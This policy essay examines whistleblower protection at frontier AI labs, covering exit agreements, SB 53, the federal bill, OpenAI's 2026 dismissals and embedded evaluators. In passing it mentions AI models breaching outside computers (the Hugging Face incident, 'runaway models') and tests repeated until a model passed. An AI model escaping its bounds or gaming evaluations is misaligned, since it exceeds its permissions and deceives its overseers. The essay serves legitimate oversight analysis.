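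Hilton's experience also counts against Austin. On 24 May, the day after OpenAI announced that it was releasing former staff from non-disparagement agreements, Hilton posted that he had signed his "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He had left the company more than a year earlier. Eleven days after the post, he signed the open letter. This is only one case, but the timing is what one would expect if the agreement had been keeping him from speaking out.

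Beth Barnes, the former OpenAI employee who found confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power a bigger deterrent than money, wrote in comments that Mowshowitz reproduces that she, like Austin, had assumed the agreement did not forbid reasonable, factual criticism. But it probably still had some effect on her, because she wanted labs to trust her to keep her word. She added that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than advocates. Changing the rules on equity would not address either motive.

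Other obstacles have little to do with exit agreements. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using official channels, and another who believed that going to the government would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Most insiders at frontier labs don't know whether their company has an internal whistleblowing policy, according to the notes for *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode about a group that surveyed them. Austin was right that contracts explain only part of the silence, but insiders who stay silent for other reasons may still have concerns to report.

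### How much protection can achieve

Supporters of whistleblower protection disagree about how much to expect from it. Frances Haugen, who released tens of thousands of internal Facebook documents in 2021, expects the most. The headline of an October radio item, WKNO's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope* (2026), gives her view of how to rein in AI. Speaking about technology in general, she told GZERO Media that the gap between fast technology and slow governments will keep widening, and that the best way to narrow it is to encourage and protect people who speak out. That is a good reason to want early warnings, but it is less clear why a government too slow to write rules would act quickly on a warning.

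Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, make a more modest case, which they say reflects their own views and not the Institute's. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a Californian policy report, Bullock and Arnold (2025) call whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". A company can comply by not retaliating, without needing a licence or having to delay a product. They suggest this may be why Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually an opponent of heavy regulation, reacted favourably to the Californian bill that became SB 53.

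This argument works for the narrow laws they have in mind, where reports go to the government or stay inside the company. It doesn't automatically apply to the open letter's fourth principle, because having to tolerate public leaks of confidential information would harm a company.

Bullock and Arnold nonetheless expect whistleblowers to provide a lot of useful information, even if governments develop better sources of their own. They point out that the Securities and Exchange Commission has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The comparison is somewhat generous, because the Commission pays for tips and has detailed laws to enforce. They partly acknowledge this, writing that protecting people from retaliation is "only one lever" and that handling their information properly may matter even more. They therefore want a secure government hotline or office for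 AI disclosures.

Harris also treats protection as one of several measures, alongside mandatory testing and common standards. This seems the most plausible of the three views, because a regulator can do much more with an employee's report of a skipped test if the law required the test. But Bullock and Arnold saw little chance of mandatory testing in the United States soon, which makes whistleblowers more important in the meantime.

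Several of these disagreements depend on questions of fact. Achiam's objection depends on whether labs tell their safety staff less once the law protects disclosures, and Austin's on whether people speak up once the contracts and threats are gone. Newton's doubts would be more convincing if insiders' detailed claims proved minor or wrong. For Haugen, Harris and the lawyers, much depends on whether anyone with the power to change a lab's behaviour acts on what insiders report.

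## What laws, companies and insiders have done since 2024

### Equity that staff can still lose

Harris told Bartlett in November 2025 that insiders who spoke out would lose all their stock options. That overstated the risk at OpenAI, which had promised eighteen months earlier not to cancel vested units, but its staff could still lose equity that had not yet vested. Lab employees usually receive shares that vest over several years, and a dismissal stops the vesting. An engineer fired one year into a four-year grant worth $4 million would keep about $1 million and lose about $3 million, even without a special clause in an exit agreement. Courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, so it is uncertain whether the law would help, according to Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for two non-profits that want stronger protection.

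Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about the whole industry, left without any Anthropic equity. He told Mills (2026), in Axios's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been there for four months and that staff must stay for six before any stock vests. He would presumably have kept his first shares if he had published the same warning two months later, so his case doesn't show that Anthropic punishes critics. He still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, the day after he publicly accused it of gambling with people's lives. Under OpenAI's exit papers of early 2024, he could have lost that equity for the accusation, although one day is a very short test of whether OpenAI has changed.

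Coxon thought giving up the shares made him more credible. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. Sceptics often suspect that warnings from the labs are meant to make the product sound powerful. Equity can therefore make a warning less credible even when it doesn't prevent one, which Harris's argument leaves out.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which sets out its safety commitments, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to keep such clauses secret. Like OpenAI's retreat, this protects a former employee's freedom to criticise but does not address unvested shares.

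Tender offers may matter less in future, because former staff of a listed company can sell their shares on the stock exchange once any waiting period ends. In September, both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to an Associated Press report carried in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Anthropic did so on 19 November.

### Dangers that break no law

The 2024 signatories complained that whistleblower protections did not cover dangers that were legal. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill, both address this complaint, but they differ greatly in how many people they would help.

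| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors, at any company |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | A security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
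| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and people in the company with power over the employee or the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company with power over the employee or the problem |
| Remedy | Court orders against retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

Neither protects someone who goes to a newspaper. If an insider's report to an agency produces no result, the only further protected step would be to go to Congress, and only under the federal bill.

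SB 53 sets a high bar for reports of dangers that break no law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If an employee thinks a chatbot is likely to push a few vulnerable users to suicide, that danger is serious but falls well below the threshold. However, their comparison omits the other kind of report that SB 53 protects. The Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a lab that skips a test promised in its framework now breaks California law. A member of its risk staff can report that without having to show that anyone might die. This largely addresses Jacob Hilton's worry about a safety team that is given too little time to carry out the company's own plan.

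Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who is protected and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. The final version covers only employees who work on risk, which leaves out most employees. An engineer who maintains servers and notices that someone has switched off a safeguard would not qualify. If switching it off broke the law, the engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects employees who report violations. The narrowing therefore does the most harm when the dangerous conduct is legal, which is the case the 2024 signatories cared about.

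The federal bill is much broader. Under the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a person needs only a reasonable belief that there is a problem, and no contract can waive the protection, so a company could not use an NDA to punish a protected report. The ban on retaliation extends to "post-employment" terms, which would probably cover excluding a former employee from a share sale. William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee, one of the permitted audiences, about holes that could have let engineers steal GPT-4. His account fits the bill's definition of a security vulnerability almost exactly.

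Someone who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the person could sue in federal court and have a jury hear the case.

The bill's weakest point is its treatment of dangers. An employee must reasonably believe both that a substantial danger exists and that there was a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues found no precedent for this wording in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a company could cite any response, however cosmetic, as its defence. Suppose an employee had warned a regulator of the risk that led to the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI had added one more monitor after hearing the concern, its lawyers could say it had responded appropriately. The employee might still win, but would have to show that the monitor was inadequate, which is hard to prove without access to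 the company's records.

In July 2026 Gitau and colleagues proposed deleting those words and making many other changes. The changes would protect reports of breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53, list equity explicitly among the remedies, and treat any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer could show otherwise. They would also forbid retaliation through a person's visa, a powerful threat against foreign researchers, and fine companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for each violation. The proposals come from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, two groups that support the bill, and have not been filed as amendments in Congress.

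They also want to protect people who go public when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. This is close to the fourth principle of the 2024 letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz thought went too far. This protection would give Harris more of what he wants than anything in the current bill. But a judge would decide only afterwards whether the insider had been right to give up on official channels, and that risk might deter a cautious employee.

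The bill has made little progress. Senator Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and the Senate sent it to committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a tracker last updated in June 2026, lists no later action, and there is no sign that the bill has moved since. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons put nearly identical protections into an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote. Congress was still working on the defence bill at the start of December.

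By then other AI bills were getting more attention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. If one passes, insiders will have somewhere more useful to report their concerns. Charlie Bullock and Mackenzie Arnold thought this mattered at least as much as protection from retaliation.

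### Company channels and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who want to raise concerns internally have more formal options than in 2024. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's October 2024 policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the company's safety commitments. SB 53 has since made such a channel compulsory for large developers. They must let staff who work on risk report anonymously, update the person who made the report each month on what they have done about it, and brief their directors every quarter. The 2024 signatories had also asked for an anonymous route to regulators and an independent body, but the Act does not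 require companies to provide that route.

The dismissals at OpenAI in 2026 are an imperfect test of whether people can safely use such channels, because the two sides disagree about why they happened. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company fired a senior safety executive in January, within weeks of her objecting to the launch of an "adult mode" and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies.

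Nobody outside the company can tell who is right, and a law would only partly solve that problem. SB 53 probably would not have covered her warning about danger, since an adult mode is unlikely to cause a catastrophe as the law defines it. She might have qualified under the federal bill. She would then have had to show only that her objection contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would have had to give clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Even if she lost, she would have been able to challenge the company's explanation in a legal proceeding.

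The Wall Street Journal made the second case public on 1 October: the firing of the three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). In response, they wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and posted the letter publicly. On 9 October OpenAI answered that an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

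According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. OpenAI itself had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three researchers for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

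According to Koch and his co-authors, who campaign for whistleblowers, Wang said an IT error at OpenAI meant she could still see an executive's email, and that she opened it by accident and reported it within minutes. If she is right, her case may not involve an outside organisation.

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, so its explanation is hard to assess. A company that invites evaluators in still needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and breaking those rules could be a fair reason to dismiss someone. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would clearly have protected Korbak or Balesni for talking to outside groups, because a private evaluator is neither a regulator nor a manager. Both sides think trust has suffered, but they disagree about who damaged it. The researchers said the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made people less willing to speak freely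 about safety, while OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Joshua Achiam had predicted in 2024 that leaks would destroy trust between safety staff and their colleagues.

### Insiders speaking in public

General warnings from insiders have become much more common and, it seems, much safer. In 2024 nobody then working at OpenAI was willing to sign the right-to-warn letter by name. In July 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed it. Leo Gao of OpenAI added a personal comment that the world is "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

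Harris was almost certainly referring to this letter two months later, when he told The National News Desk that "1,300 employees from the labs" had signed a letter "saying we need to slow down frontier development" (*Former Google employee & nonprofit co-founder adds to growing calls*, 2026). He cited it to show how far concern had spread inside the industry. His number is somewhat higher than the published counts from July. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) was published on 28 July, and the statement's own website listed 1,171 names a day later. More people may well have signed by September.

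His description of what they signed is less accurate, because it makes the request sound stronger than it was. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", which asks for the ability to slow down and leaves the decision to use it for later. Someone who thinks AI should go at full speed this year could sign it. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story carried by ABC7, also described it as a call to slow down.

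The statement is good evidence for Harris's claim that people inside the labs are worried. It is weak evidence that they are afraid to tell the public, because employees take little risk in signing when a chief executive has signed too. It also contains no secrets, such as which tests a given model failed, only the view of over a thousand insiders that AI could outrun their ability to control it.

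Coxon's resignation had a similar limit. On 8 September he wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately commented to Fortune. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger could write this under his own name, which suggests that Anthropic tolerated very blunt criticism, at least when it was general.

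Although the Axios headline called Coxon a whistleblower, he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Harris makes the same argument, but Coxon had looked for evidence of it at close range for four months and had none to offer about Anthropic. Casey Newton's complaint that the 2024 letter lacked specifics also applies to Coxon.

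Even so, people with power reacted quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Harris discussed the growing calls for restraint with Fox News after the resignation. By the time the full interview appeared on 19 September, Amodei had called for a collective effort to slow down, according to the notes to Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026). According to the same notes, members of the Trump administration, including the President, questioned the timing of the warnings, less than two months before the midterm elections. The resignation cannot be credited with all of this, since the summer's incidents with runaway models had already alarmed many people. But Coxon got attention without revealing any secrets, which gives some support to Austin's view that people with something important to say can find a way to say it.

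### What outside evaluators can see

If outsiders could inspect the labs directly, the public would depend less on employees willing to risk their jobs. Both companies have moved in this direction. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

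OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisation to delay publication. A delay might be harmless for a study of long-term trends, but if a report describes a problem with a model about to go on sale, a delay of a few weeks could mean that customers are using the model before they can read about the problem.

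The government is pushing the companies in the same direction. At the end of September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch and his co-authors note that President Trump called the commitments "morally binding". According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

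Outsiders have already discovered incidents that a lab had not disclosed. Koch and his co-authors write that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and kept another incident quiet for weeks until external investigators discovered it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." In these cases the models had got into other people's computers, so outsiders could find evidence of it. A cancelled test leaves no such evidence, and an evaluator with a fixed scope may not know to ask about it.

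Evaluators therefore still need employees who will talk to them. An embedded researcher may learn much less from the official test results than from an engineer who mentions over lunch that the team repeated the test until the model passed. After the October dismissals, engineers at OpenAI may wonder whether such a conversation is safe. Gitau and colleagues point out that under the federal bill evaluators are neither employees nor contractors of the lab they inspect, so the lab could also retaliate against them for reporting what they saw. They propose extending protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.
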